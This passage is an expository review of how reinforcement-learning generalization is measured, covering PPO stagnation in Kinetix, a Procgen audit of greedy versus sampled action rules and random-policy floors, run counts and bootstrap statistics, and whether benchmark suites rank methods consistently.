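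To test whether the agent could control unfamiliar bodies, the researchers separately put the blue shape out of reach at the top of the scene and measured whether the agent moved its body underneath it. An agent trained on medium levels did this very well with a car and a body driven by thrusters, and somewhat less well with a snake. With 2,000 randomly generated bodies, it still tended to move toward the blue shape, but less reliably. No body could reach the shape, so a count of solved levels would not have measured this skill.

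Varied training can also help with a level on which direct practice fails. In Car-Ramp, a car must back away from the goal to gain enough speed to jump a gap. Agents trained only on this level for a billion steps never reached the goal. An agent trained for 5 billion steps on generated large levels reached it about 5 percent of the time before it had seen the level, and did so reliably after a little practice on it. This agent had much more training in total, but more practice on Car-Ramp alone might not have helped the others, because they never had a success to learn from. Matthews and colleagues stress that this happened on only 2 of the 74 levels.

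### One million environments at once

An agent can stop improving even when it has plenty of levels and steps. In *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments* (2026), Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues found that Kinetix agents trained with the usual settings leveled off before 10 billion steps and then got worse.

They trace this to how PPO learns. PPO plays many copies of the game, uses the results to estimate which changes would improve the policy, makes those changes and repeats. The estimate is noisy because it comes from a limited sample of play. Early in training, the possible improvements are large enough to stand out from the noise. Later they are small, and if the policy still changes a lot at each update, it moves back and forth around a good policy without reaching it.

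An experiment with 512 generated robots supports this explanation. After agents stopped improving, the researchers tightened the limit on how far the policy could change, and the agents immediately began learning again. They eventually did as well as agents trained with the tighter limit from the start, so the network and the training levels had been adequate. Loosening the limit on a good agent made it worse.

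Playing more copies of the game before each update reduces the noise in that update. Kinetix usually runs 2,048 copies for 256 steps each between updates. Beukman and colleagues increased this to 1,048,576 copies on 128 graphics processors. If the copies provide independent samples, 512 times as many should reduce the noise by a factor of $\sqrt{512}$, or about 23. But a trillion steps then allow about 3,700 updates, compared with 1.9 million under the usual settings.

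With a million copies, agents kept improving up to a trillion steps and scored far above the earlier results. The benefit was greatest on large levels, while about 65,000 copies seemed to be enough for small ones. These scores come from new random levels like those used in training. Results on the hand-designed levels were noisier but followed the same general trend. The weak 2024 result on large levels therefore seems to be at least partly a failure of training rather than a limit on what agents can learn from Kinetix's levels.

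The number of copies may not be the only cause of the improvement. Each copy usually plays a different level, so a larger batch is also more varied. The largest run also examined many more candidate levels, although examining more levels with 8,192 copies was not enough to prevent stagnation. With 8,192 copies, an agent that learned five times more slowly also avoided the early plateau, but it would have taken too long to train, so using a million copies was partly a way to finish sooner.

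The baseline's settings are also uncertain. Beukman and colleagues state that their run with 2,048 copies used the original Kinetix settings, but they list PPO's limit on policy changes as 0.2, while the Kinetix paper lists 0.02. One figure may be a misprint. If the baseline used the looser limit, it would have been more likely to stagnate, and the comparison would overstate the benefit of extra copies. The study covers only tasks with frequent rewards, so its advice may not apply to games such as NetHack, where an agent must explore for a long time before it receives any reward.

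### Too little training or too few levels

Fast environments let researchers vary the number of levels and the amount of training separately. For example, agents trained on 16,000 CoinRun levels could play each level as often as the agents trained on 100 levels did. That would take about 41 billion steps per agent, or 11 hours at a million steps per second.

If the test score rises when the agent trains longer on the same levels, the agent had trained too little, and if it rises only when the experimenter adds levels, the agent had too few levels. If neither change raises the score, the result is harder to interpret, because the algorithm may have stagnated. It may also have stagnated in XLand-MiniGrid's trillion-step run and in the full Craftax game, where ten times as much training barely helped. Researchers could check for stagnation by limiting policy changes more tightly partway through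 a run, as Beukman and colleagues did. If the agent starts improving again, its earlier score was not the best it could achieve by training on those levels.

Longer training can also expose an agent to levels that the generator rarely produces. Suppose that one generated level in a billion requires the car to back up before a jump. An agent that trains on 10 million levels has about a 1 percent chance of encountering such a level, while an agent that trains on 10 billion should encounter about ten. But more training can't expose an agent to levels that the generator is unable to produce. Kinetix simulates only rigid shapes, so an agent trained there would never handle a rope or a liquid, even after a trillion steps. To test an agent on either, researchers would have to extend the simulator or use another environment.

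## Audits of how the generalization gap is measured

Two researchers can test the same trained agent on the same set of levels and report different generalization gaps, because the result depends on how the agent turns its policy into actions and on which levels the test happens to draw. In a September 2026 preprint, Keshari, an independent researcher, measured both effects in Procgen and checked how other researchers' code handles them.

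The preprint compares every gap with a random floor. This floor is the return of a policy that chooses each action with equal probability, measured on the same levels with the same testing code. It takes only minutes to measure because the policy needs no training.

### Two ways to choose an action

Keshari trained PPO agents on 200 easy levels of eight Procgen games for 8 million steps, about a third of the usual 25 million. Each game had six training runs, three with IMPALA-CNN and three with a variant that combines image features at several scales. StarPilot, FruitBot and Heist also had runs of 25 million steps. After training, each agent played 384 episodes on its training levels and 384 on 100 held-out levels. A random policy played the same levels.

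Every agent took these tests under two rules for choosing actions. Under the sampled rule, the agent picks an action at random according to its policy's probabilities, as it does in training. Under the greedy rule, it always takes the most probable action. If the policy gives "left" a probability of 0.98, the two rules almost always give the same action. If "left" is the most probable action at only 0.12, the greedy agent still goes left every time it sees that screen, while the sampled agent does so 12% of the time.

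The table shows average returns on held-out levels after 8 million steps. The last column lists Procgen's published minimum, which is the return of Cobbe and colleagues' blind agent.

| Game | Random floor | Sampled | Greedy | Blind agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarPilot | 1.67 | 18.35 | 17.89 | 2.5 |
| FruitBot | −2.66 | 22.89 | 25.79 | −1.5 |
| BigFish | 0.84 | 2.82 | 3.19 | 1 |
| CoinRun | 3.28 | 5.72 | 3.57 | 5 |
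| Miner | 1.17 | 5.93 | 0.60 | 1.5 |
| Dodgeball | 0.47 | 1.09 | 0.82 | 1.5 |
| BossFight | 0.09 | 1.36 | 2.28 | 0.5 |
| Heist | 3.15 | 2.88 | 0.45 | 3.5 |

In Miner, the same agents earned five times a random agent's score when they sampled their actions and about half of it when they acted greedily. This happened in all six runs. A researcher who tested only with greedy actions would conclude that the agents were worse than chance on new Miner levels. In FruitBot, greedy actions scored higher in all six runs, so no single correction converts between greedy and sampled scores.

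The rule for choosing actions also changes the gap. In Miner, the gap is 1.55 when agents sample their actions and 0.61 when they act greedily. The greedy gap is smaller only because greedy agents also do badly on the training levels, where they earn 1.21 compared with 7.48 for agents that sample.

### Why greedy play can be worse than random play

Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, give an example of how a greedy agent fails. An agent sees a picture of a piece of clothing and has to name it. It loses a point for each wrong answer, and the episode continues until it answers correctly. A greedy agent always gives the answer it rates most probable, so if that answer is wrong for a new picture, it repeats it indefinitely. Ghosh and colleagues compared this agent with one that guessed at random after its first mistake and another that tried the possible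 answers in order of confidence. All three did equally well on the training pictures, but the greedy agent did worst on new ones.

Their explanation is that limited training leaves the agent uncertain about what a new level requires, even when the screen shows everything. If $D$ is what the agent could learn from its training levels and $M$ is one possible version of the environment, the expected test return of a policy $\pi$ is an average over the versions that fit the evidence:

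$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{M}\left[J_M(\pi) \mid D\right]$$

In any single version of an environment, at least one optimal policy always takes the same action in the same state. But the policy with the highest average return across all versions may need to vary its actions in the same state or remember what it has tried.

Repeated mistakes are especially harmful in Procgen because its games are deterministic and the standard agents have no memory. If a greedy agent in a Heist maze returns to a screen it has already seen, it will repeat the same loop until time runs out. An agent that samples its actions and has a 10 percent chance of leaving the loop on each circuit has an 88 percent chance of getting out within 20 circuits.

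Keshari considers this kind of repetition a plausible cause of the low greedy scores but did not isolate its effect. Another possible cause is that some actions are equivalent, such as the three in Miner that move the agent left. If a policy gives each of them a probability of 0.2 and gives "up" 0.4, the greedy agent goes up, even though the policy favors left by 60 percent to 40. Keshari tested this by adding up the probabilities of equivalent actions before choosing. The new rule changed the agent's behavior on 38 percent of steps in Miner and 73 percent in Heist, but held-out returns in both games stayed below the floor. Split probabilities therefore don't seem to be the main problem, though the test is imperfect. The rule also lowered the return in StarPilot, where it should have made little difference, so it may have grouped actions that weren't equivalent.

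Some methods have the agent explore during the test, so requiring it to act greedily would remove part of the method. In *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL*, Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues (2023) train a group of policies to earn reward and a separate policy to visit as many different places as possible. During the test, the agent follows the reward-seeking policies when they agree on an action and explores when they don't. After training on 200 levels, it solved 83 percent of new Maze levels and 74 percent of new Heist levels.

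### A gap with no transfer behind it

Heist gives 10 points for reaching the gem and nothing otherwise, so its returns can be converted into success rates. Keshari's sampled agents completed about 29 percent of held-out levels, the random policy 32 percent and the greedy agents 5 percent. The difference between the sampled agents and the random policy could be due to chance, yet the sampled agents had a statistically clear generalization gap of 1.54 points.

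After 25 million steps, the return on the training levels had risen to 6.94, but the held-out return was 3.00, still no better than the floor of 3.15. The gap had grown to 3.94. These agents also trained on 256 copies of the game at a time instead of 16, but neither this nor the extra steps measurably improved the return on new levels.

When the held-out return is at the floor, the gap is roughly the training return minus a constant. Such a gap shows that the agent learned its training levels without learning to play new ones, but comparing two of them can't show which agent generalizes better. In Heist, for example, the gap after 25 million steps was 4.47 for IMPALA-CNN and 3.41 for the multi-scale network, a statistically significant difference. But their held-out returns were 2.67, slightly below the floor, and 3.34, slightly above it, and neither was clearly different from the floor.

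Zisselman and colleagues produced a more extreme case by hiding the walls and the goal in Maze. An agent with memory could still solve training mazes by bumping into walls to work out which of the 128 it was in. It solved 85 percent of them but did only about as well as a random policy in new mazes.

Zisselman and colleagues' agent learned to solve most new Heist levels from the same number of training levels, so scores near the floor are not inherent to the game, though they may be typical of ordinary PPO. Keshari notes that the easy-mode curve for held-out Heist levels in the original Procgen paper ends near 2, which is also below the random floor.

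Measuring the floor on both sets of levels helps to detect a difference in difficulty. If $F_{\text{train}}$ and $F_{\text{test}}$ are the random policy's returns, an adjusted gap is

$$(R_{\text{train}} - F_{\text{train}}) - (R_{\text{test}} - F_{\text{test}})$$

For Heist after 25 million steps, subtracting the random policy's score on each set of levels changes the generalization gap from 3.94 to $(6.94 - 3.54) - (3.00 - 3.15) = 3.55$. The random policy scored 0.39 points higher on the training levels than on the test levels, but that difference has a standard error of about 0.34, so the two sets may be equally hard.

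### Random play is a low bar

The random policy scores below Procgen's published minimum in all eight games. In CoinRun, its normalized return is −0.34, and it reaches the coin on about a third of the levels, compared with about half for the blind agent.

An agent can therefore score above the random floor without using the screen well. In Dodgeball, the sampled agents scored significantly above the floor but below the blind agent. In CoinRun, they scored well above the floor, but their normalized return was only 0.14. Keshari acknowledges that a blind agent, or one that always presses the best single button, would be a stricter reference.

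The published constants have a different weakness because they come from other levels and another researcher's code. Training a new blind agent and testing it on the same levels would avoid both problems, but would require another training run for each game.

### Random-looking policies that play well

Researchers sometimes judge whether a policy has finished learning by its entropy, which measures how evenly it spreads probability over the actions:

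$$H = -\sum_a p(a)\ln p(a)$$

Entropy is zero if the policy always takes the same action and $\ln 15 \approx 2.71$ if it chooses among all 15 actions with equal probability. Keshari set a cutoff of 2.0, above which a policy might seem undecided. Entropy exceeded this cutoff in six of the eight games, including Miner and FruitBot, where the sampled agents were far above the floor.

In the eight games, which have only 4 to 11 distinct actions, between 32 and 66 percent of the measured entropy came from choices among buttons with the same effect. For example, an agent that always goes left but chooses evenly among three leftward buttons has an entropy of $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$, although its behavior is completely predictable. High entropy is thus a reason to compare an agent with the floor, but it can't replace the comparison.

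### What the code of twelve projects does

To find out which rule other researchers use, Keshari read the released code of twelve Procgen projects from 2019 to 2025, including the original benchmark and Prioritized Level Replay. Eleven of them test agents on held-out levels, and all eleven sample the actions of PPO and similar agents.

In nine of the eleven projects, the line of code that runs the test doesn't specify the rule for choosing actions. Three of these rely on a function's default setting, and six reuse the code that plays training episodes. The audit found no project that measured training and test returns in different ways, so the omission mainly makes results harder to interpret and repeat. Someone who downloads a published agent and tests it with greedy actions could get a very different score without knowing why.

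Six projects report a running average of recent test episodes played during training. The agent never learns from these episodes, but the average combines results from several successive versions of its policy. For example, if the test return rises steadily from 4 to 6 over that period, the reported average is about 5, while the final agent earns 6. Keshari did not measure how large this effect is in the six projects. The audit covers only released code, which may differ from what the researchers ran for their papers, and Keshari does not claim that any published number is wrong.

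### Different test levels, different conclusions

Procgen selects the levels for each episode at random, and the selection changes every time unless the experimenter supplies a seed. Keshari compared the two networks' held-out returns in Heist on three selections of 128 episodes each, using the same trained agents. The p-value, the probability of seeing at least as large a difference if the networks were equally good, ranged from 0.028 to 0.27. At the usual cutoff of 0.05, one selection would have supported a claim that the networks differ and another would not.

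This is unsurprising with only 128 episodes. The mean score of an agent that completes 30 percent of Heist levels then has a standard error of about 0.4 points, and the two networks differed by only 0.67 points. The difference between their gaps was larger and remained significant on every selection.

Fixing the seed makes a result repeatable, but the repeated selection of levels may be a lucky one. Keshari therefore averaged each agent's return over the three selections. An experimenter could instead test the agent on each of the 100 held-out levels equally often, which would remove this source of chance. Neither approach adds evidence about how a training method performs with a new training seed, so repeated tests of one agent can't count as separate experiments.

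### Limits of the Procgen audit

The experiments come from a single-author preprint and cover one algorithm on half of Procgen's games. The agents were also weak, with a mean normalized return of 0.19 on held-out levels after 8 million steps. Keshari left out the usual reward rescaling and ran 16 copies of each game instead of the training software's standard 64. Beukman and colleagues found that small batches can make PPO stagnate, so this setup may have produced policies that spread probability unusually evenly across actions.

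Better training would probably shrink the difference between the two rules in many games. In StarPilot, where the policy had the lowest entropy, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. But in Heist, even the agents that trained for 25 million steps earned only 0.92 with greedy actions, so the problem isn't confined to very short runs.

The statistical evidence is also limited. Keshari wrote the analysis plan after seeing a first set of results from the same agents, and six runs were too few to settle some comparisons. In BigFish and BossFight, every sampled run scored above the floor, but the scores varied so much that their averages were not significantly above it after correction for testing eight games.

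### How many training runs are enough

Training the same method twice produces different agents because the starting weights and early actions are partly random. Cobbe and colleagues used three or four runs for their main Procgen results. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) reports that three to ten runs per task are typical of the field.

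To see how misleading a few runs can be, Agarwal and colleagues trained each of five algorithms 100 times on 26 Atari games, then repeatedly drew smaller samples from those runs. The median score over the games varied so much between samples that reliable comparisons could require 50 to 100 runs. Few researchers can do that many, so Agarwal and colleagues recommend reporting a range instead of a single score. Their method, the stratified bootstrap, resamples the runs within each game and recalculates the overall score thousands of times, then reports the range that contains the middle 95 percent.

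They also recommend the interquartile mean, which discards the lowest and highest quarters of the scores. With 16 games and ten runs of each, it averages the middle 80 of the 160 scores. A few extreme runs can't distort it, but it can hide consistent failure. If a method earned nothing in four of the 16 games, the interquartile mean could discard all 40 of those scores.

Agarwal and colleagues reanalyzed published Procgen results and found that many claimed improvements looked doubtful. They estimated the probability that a run of the newer method would beat a run of the older one on a randomly chosen game, where 50 percent means no advantage. For several claims, this probability was only 50 to 70 percent. For UCB-DrAC against Prioritized Level Replay, which it had reportedly surpassed, it was 40 to 50 percent. This measure ignores the size of an improvement, so a tiny but consistent gain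 would score close to 100 percent.

Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, doubt that better statistics can make comparisons based on a few runs reliable. They ran each of eight algorithms about 334,000 times on each of 14 simple tasks, treated the results as the true values, and checked how often bootstrap confidence intervals from smaller samples contained them. Depending on how they weighted the tasks, the intervals needed between 10 and 100 runs to become reliable, and identifying the best algorithm could take hundreds or thousands.

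Agarwal and colleagues had found such ranges reliable with about ten runs. The disagreement probably comes partly from the later study's stricter standard, which required the ranges for all eight algorithms to be correct at once. To meet this standard, Jordan and colleagues divided the permitted error of 5 percent by $8 \times 14 = 112$. The resulting ranges depend on very rare outcomes, which are hard to estimate from ten runs.

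Testing a single method with a hundred runs of every Procgen game would take 200 days on one graphics processor in easy mode and more than four years in hard mode. Jordan and colleagues therefore argue that researchers should supplement benchmark scores with controlled experiments on how an algorithm works. Moving the coin in CoinRun is one such experiment, since it reveals what the agent learned to pursue. Jordan and colleagues surveyed 144 papers from the 2022 NeurIPS conference and found that 91 percent compared performance on benchmarks, while 35 percent included a controlled experiment of this kind.

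*CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, reports a less discouraging result from 20 runs on each of eight tasks. The 95 percent range averaged plus or minus 90 percent of the mean score with two runs, 40 percent with three and 22 percent with five. The paper concludes that runs beyond the fifth add little on most tasks. Five runs may be enough to detect a large improvement, but a range of plus or minus 22 percent is often too wide to separate two methods whose scores differ by 10 percent.

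### A reporting checklist

The checklist below combines Keshari's recommendations with those of Agarwal and colleagues, who also ask researchers to publish the score of every run. The right-hand column shows the entries for the Heist agents trained for 25 million steps.

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Training and test levels | 200 easy training levels; 100 held-out levels |
| Version of the agent | The final policy, not a running average |
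| Action rule | Sampled, on both sets of levels |
| Selection of levels | Three selections with fixed seeds, 128 episodes each, on both sets |
| Number of training runs | 12, six with each network |
| Return on training levels | 6.94 |
| Return on held-out levels | 3.00 |
| Random floor on the same levels | 3.54 in training, 3.15 held out |
| Stricter reference | Blind agent, 3.5 (published constant) |
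| Held-out return minus floor | −0.15, with a 95 percent range of −0.73 to 0.44 |
| Generalization gap | 3.94, with a 95 percent range of 3.61 to 4.30 |
| Statistical tests | Chosen after a first look at the shorter runs; corrected for testing several games |

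## Whether different suites rank methods alike

Even a carefully measured score is of little use if the suite doesn't measure generalization. A suite's construct validity is the degree to which it measures the ability it is said to measure. Researchers can't check a Procgen score against a direct observation of a method's ability to generalize, so they have to test what the score's validity would imply. For example, suites that measure the same ability should rank the same methods in roughly the same order.

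Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton (2024) similarly state in *Can we hop in general?* that an algorithm that does well on one benchmark should also do well on others with similar objectives.

### Comparing ranks instead of scores

Suppose each training method $m$ has a single ability to generalize, $\theta_m$, and its scores on two suites are $X_m = f(\theta_m)$ and $Y_m = g(\theta_m)$, where $f$ and $g$ both increase with ability. One suite might count floors climbed and the other fish eaten, so the scores aren't comparable across suites. But if $\theta_a > \theta_b$, method $a$ scores higher than method $b$ on both suites, so the two rankings must be identical.

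Spearman's rank correlation measures how close two rankings come to this:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_m d_m^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of methods and $d_m$ is the difference between method $m$'s two ranks. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated ones give about 0. The table shows four invented methods.

| Method | Suite 1 score | Suite 1 rank | Suite 2 score | Suite 2 rank | $d^2$ |
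|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 1 | 31 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0.55 | 2 | 12 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 0.50 | 3 | 24 | 2 | 1 |
| D | 0.20 | 4 | 9 | 4 | 0 |

The correlation is $1 - 12/60 = 0.8$. This is weak evidence that the suites agree, because four of the 24 possible orderings would give 0.8 or more, so unrelated suites would reach it by chance one time in six. The correlation also ignores the size of the differences. B and C are nearly tied on the first suite, and another training run might have swapped them.

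Two suites might rank methods alike because both favor methods that learn quickly, so their agreement doesn't prove that they measure generalization. A valid test of generalization should therefore also rank methods somewhat differently from a test of learning speed.

### The 2020 Procgen competition

*Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (Mohanty, Kolobov and colleagues, 2021) describes a competition at NeurIPS 2020 that ranked methods on both sample efficiency and generalization. It drew 545 registrants. Entrants submitted training code rather than trained agents, and the organizers ran it on the 16 Procgen games and four new games that entrants never saw: Caterpillar, Gemjourney, Hovercraft and Safezone. Teams could tune their methods to the public games, but the same code had to train agents from scratch on the hidden ones.

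Each agent trained for 8 million steps, within two hours on one graphics processor, and then played 1,000 random levels. Agents trained on 200 levels of each game in the generalization track and on unlimited levels in the sample-efficiency track. The table gives the mean normalized returns of the ten finalists and the organizers' baseline, a copy of the PPO agent from the original Procgen study.

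| Team | Base algorithm | 200 levels | Unlimited levels | Rank, 200 levels | Rank, unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRI | PPG | 0.608 | 0.768 | 1 | 1 |
| MSRL | PPO | 0.529 | 0.670 | 2 | 7 |
| Alpha | Not listed | 0.519 | 0.707 | 3 | 4 |
| ttom | PPO | 0.494 | 0.639 | 4 | 9 |
| Gamma | PPG | 0.490 | 0.723 | 5 | 3 |
| zero | SAC | 0.470 | 0.643 | 6 | 8 |
| Xiaocheng Tang | PPO | 0.452 | 0.692 | 7 | 5 |
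| Joao Schapke | P3O | 0.445 | 0.734 | 8 | 2 |
| Paseul | Not listed | 0.396 | 0.585 | 9 | 10 |
| three_thirds | Reactor and SAC | 0.369 | 0.692 | 10 | 6 |
| Baseline | PPO | 0.200 | 0.370 | 11 | 11 |

Phasic Policy Gradient (PPG) extends PPO by partly separating policy training from the training of value predictions, which lets it reuse more of its experience. The paper's text says the top two teams in the generalization track used PPG, but its table lists a PPO team second.

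The finalists' rankings in the two tracks have a correlation of 0.30. Two unrelated rankings of ten teams would correlate at least this strongly, in either direction, about 40 percent of the time. Including the baseline, which came last in both tracks, raises the correlation to 0.47. Adding a few methods that do badly on both tests could therefore make the tests seem to agree.

The low correlation suggests that the 200-level test measures something other than learning speed. But teams could enter different programs in the two tracks, which may explain some of the changes in rank. The final score was also the best of three trials, which favors methods whose results vary.

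The published ranking averages all 20 games, so it can't show whether the teams that did best on the public games also did best on the hidden ones. Hidden games had half the weight in earlier rounds but only a fifth in the final. TRI beat MSRL by 0.079. If they had tied on the public games, TRI would have needed an average lead of 0.40 on the hidden games, so its overall lead probably came at least partly from the public games. ttom finished only 0.004 ahead of Gamma, so an average difference of 0.02 on the hidden games could have decided their order.

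### Tuning and network design

The finalists' scores depended on much more than the base algorithm. MSRL used ordinary PPO with a penalty on large network weights, a differently sized network and extensive tuning. It scored 0.529 on the 200-level test, compared with 0.200 for the baseline, a gain about four times the gap between MSRL and the winner.

Changes to the network were particularly effective. Widening the layers of IMPALA-CNN produced ttom's biggest single improvement. Averaging the final image features over the screen also helped, and reduced the number of parameters. The team called zero replaced IMPALA-CNN with a network that had a quarter as many parameters and performed much better in the team's tests.

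ttom and Gamma both used layers with 32, 64 and 64 channels, ttom with PPO and Gamma with PPG. They scored almost the same with 200 levels, but Gamma was 0.084 ahead with unlimited levels. The programs differed in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the algorithm. It does show how little we can conclude about PPO and PPG from two papers that use different networks.

Gamma also changed how its trained agents chose actions. Agents that always took the most probable action got stuck, while those that sampled from the policy sometimes died from a bad move. The team kept sampling but made the more probable actions even more likely, which improved the scores in every game. A method's rank can therefore depend on a setting that doesn't affect training.

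The two-hour limit also influenced the ranking. Networks with memory were too slow, and extra prediction tasks reduced the number of training steps an agent could complete. Mohanty and colleagues suggest that this lost training may explain why such tasks lowered scores. With more time, the same methods might have ranked higher.

### PPO and Rainbow

Cobbe and colleagues compared PPO with Rainbow on all 16 Procgen games, training each for 200 million steps on the full distribution of levels. PPO performed more consistently across the games, but Rainbow did significantly better in several. A researcher's preference between the two could therefore depend on which games are in the suite.

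The result also depended on an adjustment to Rainbow. With its usual settings, Rainbow struggled to learn anything useful. Cobbe and colleagues suspected that varied levels made its updates too noisy, so they ran eight copies of the learning process and averaged the updates. This greatly improved Rainbow's performance, but they could not explain why Rainbow still did badly in some games.

Separate studies compared the same two algorithms, PPO and Rainbow, on other suites. In Obstacle Tower, Rainbow climbed much higher than PPO in new towers after both had trained on 100 towers. In Crafter, PPO had the higher score, but Rainbow had the higher return.

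The suites' training budgets range from a million steps in Crafter to 20 million in Obstacle Tower and 200 million in Procgen. Rainbow stores its experience and learns from it repeatedly, which may help when steps are scarce. The three studies also used different implementations. Neither algorithm does best on all three suites, but the results don't show that the environments themselves are the reason.

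### How normalization changes the order

How scores are averaged across games can reverse a ranking, even when the agents and games are identical. Some papers normalize each game's return with Procgen's fixed constants before averaging, while others divide it by PPO's return and average the ratios. The next table compares two hypothetical methods with PPO, whose published test returns are 3.7 in BigFish and 8.6 in CoinRun.

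| Method | BigFish return | CoinRun return | Mean relative to PPO | Mean with fixed constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3.7 | 8.6 | 100% | 0.39 |
| A | 11.1 | 8.6 | 200% | 0.49 |
| B | 3.7 | 9.8 | 107% | 0.51 |

Method A wins easily when scores are divided by PPO's return, because tripling a very low return counts as an improvement of 200 percent. When scores are normalized with fixed constants instead, Method B wins narrowly, because it solves almost all of the CoinRun levels that PPO misses.

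Published averages can also depend heavily on one game. In *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Raileanu and Fergus report that their method, IDAAC, scored 163.7 percent of PPO's test return after training on 200 levels. IDAAC uses separate networks for the actor and the critic, and trains the actor's network to discard information about how far through a level the agent is. Its return in BigFish was five times PPO's, so if all 16 games count equally, BigFish accounted for 25 of the 64 percentage points of improvement.

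A method's rank can also depend on whether it is scored on training or test levels. Of the eight methods in that comparison, PPG did best on the training levels, with 144.5 percent of PPO's return compared with 132.2 percent for IDAAC. On the test levels, IDAAC led PPG by 163.7 to 152.2 percent. The rest of the order barely changed, and the correlation between the two rankings is 0.93, so below the top the test scores add little information about how these methods rank.

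More recent results are hard to place in the same order. In 2026, Chen and colleagues' Q-learning method averaged 0.40 on the 200-level test, 0.07 more than PPO, but the lead is 0.02 by the median over games and 0.12 by the interquartile mean. The 2020 competition winner scored 0.608 with only a third of the training steps, but that average includes four other games and comes from the best of three trials. IDAAC's 163.7 percent is on a different scale from both. These figures don't establish which method generalizes best from 200 levels.

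### The same technique in different studies

Results for the same technique can also differ between studies, even when both use Procgen. Raileanu and Fergus had their actor predict the advantage, which is how much better an action is than the policy's average choice. On four games, this worked better than predicting the value of the current situation. Garcin and colleagues later added advantage prediction to several agents and found no noticeable effect.

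The results of separating the actor and critic conflict more directly. Raileanu and Fergus cite earlier work in which separation alone made training drastically worse, so they added advantage prediction. Garcin and colleagues found that separation alone improved PPO on both training and test levels. Both used versions of the same algorithm and suite, so differences in tuning or implementation could explain the conflict.

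Evidence on exploration bonuses, which reward an agent for reaching unfamiliar situations, is also mixed. Two competition finalists added the same kind of bonus, Random Network Distillation, to PPO. ttom found that it sped up training slightly but left final performance about the same. Xiaocheng Tang got better results when the bonus kept falling throughout training instead of resetting each episode. ttom's version didn't carry over between episodes, which ttom acknowledged may have hurt its results. This difference in implementation may explain the finalists' apparent disagreement about exploration bonuses.

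In Craftax, none of the three exploration bonuses that its designers tested improved on PPO. Together with ttom's result, this suggests that such bonuses often add little, but the two studies didn't test the same agents on both suites. Neither study shows how the bonuses would rank on tasks built to require exploration, such as MiniHack's large locked rooms.

Prioritized Level Replay has a more consistent record. In Raileanu and Fergus's comparison, it scored 128.3 percent of PPO's test return on Procgen. In Craftax, it was the only method of choosing training levels that did significantly better than choosing them at random. But each result compares a suite's winner with a simple baseline, so they can't show that the two suites would rank several good curricula in the same order.

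### Direct comparisons across suites

A study that compares rankings directly should test at least two methods on both suites, ideally with the same code. Raileanu and Fergus compared PPO, PPG, IDAAC and UCB-DrAC, a method that alters the screen images during training. They used Procgen and a set of simulated control tasks with random videos playing in the background. IDAAC outperformed the other three on both suites.

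This is evidence that the two suites agree on which method ranks first. However, both contain irrelevant backgrounds, and IDAAC was designed to ignore irrelevant features. Its designers expect it to help most when the agent sees only part of the world and episodes vary in length. Two suites that share the problem a method was designed to solve are likely to agree that it works, but they might still rank other methods differently.

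Chen and colleagues also tested their method on two suites, but their results can't be used to compare rankings because they tested no other method on both. On Procgen, they compared it only with PPO. On Atari-100K, which allows 100,000 steps on each of 26 Atari games, they compared it with 11 other methods. Their method had the highest median score on Atari-100K, 1.045 compared with 0.917 for an earlier method called BBF, but BBF had the higher mean, 2.247 compared with 1.799.

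Garcin and colleagues did find one result that held in both Procgen and continuous control tasks: separate actor and critic networks came to represent different information about the environment. An explanation of how methods work may carry over between suites more reliably than a ranking of their scores, because it doesn't depend on which of two methods with similar scores ranks higher.

Most suites for testing generalization are games or robotics simulations. Taboga, Veilleux and colleagues (2026) argue in *Building2Building* that it is unclear whether progress on them extends to other fields. Their suite generates 6,000 simulated buildings in which an agent controls heating, cooling and ventilation. Separate tests change the goal, the building's physical properties, the controls available to the agent, or the type of building. Ranking Procgen methods on these buildings would be a demanding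 test of whether rankings carry over, because the two suites share neither artwork nor game rules. The methods would need adapting, since Procgen's agents choose from 15 actions while the building agents set temperatures and airflows.

### Two versions of a hopping robot

Suites can disagree for reasons unrelated to level generators. Voelcker and colleagues compared the standard OpenAI Gym and DeepMind Control Suite versions of Hopper, a task in which a simulated one-legged robot must hop forward. Both use the same physics software, but in the DeepMind version the robot has an extra joint, the reward per step stays between 0 and 1, and an episode continues after the robot falls.

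Researchers trained three algorithms, SAC, MBPO and ALM, on the Gym and DeepMind versions of a robot task, with 30 training runs. SAC learned the Gym version but struggled with the DeepMind one. MBPO and ALM, which learn a model of the robot's movements, matched or beat SAC in Gym but earned no reward in the DeepMind version. A researcher who used only Gym might therefore recommend learning a model, even though SAC did better in the DeepMind version.

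Gym ends an episode when the robot falls, which spares the agent long stretches on the ground, but this rule can't account for all of the difference in results. When Voelcker and colleagues removed it from Gym, MBPO did badly, but SAC and ALM earned about as much reward as before. Learning a model isn't always a disadvantage either, since TD-MPC2 also learns one and does well on DeepMind's version.

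A fourth algorithm, DIAYN, tries to learn behaviors that are easy to tell apart, without using a reward. In Gym it had produced a variety of hops and other movements. In the DeepMind version, where falling had no consequence, it learned to collapse into distinct poses and stay there.

If two tasks that share a name and a goal can produce such different rankings, then different rankings on Procgen and NetHack don't by themselves show that the two test different kinds of generalization. Voelcker and colleagues argue that labels such as "legged robot" are a poor guide to which tasks will rank methods alike. They want researchers to describe tasks by measurable properties instead, such as how far ahead an agent must plan to find a reward.

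### Why rankings disagree

Noise alone lowers the agreement between suites. If $r_X$ is the correlation between two repetitions of one suite's results with new training runs, and $r_Y$ is the same for another suite, a standard approximation is

$$r_{\text{observed}} \approx r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{r_X\, r_Y}$$

If each suite's repeated results correlate at 0.7, two suites that measured the same ability would also correlate at only about 0.7. An observed correlation of 0.3 would then imply a true correlation of about 0.43. Without repeated rankings, we can't tell how much of the disagreement between two suites comes from chance.

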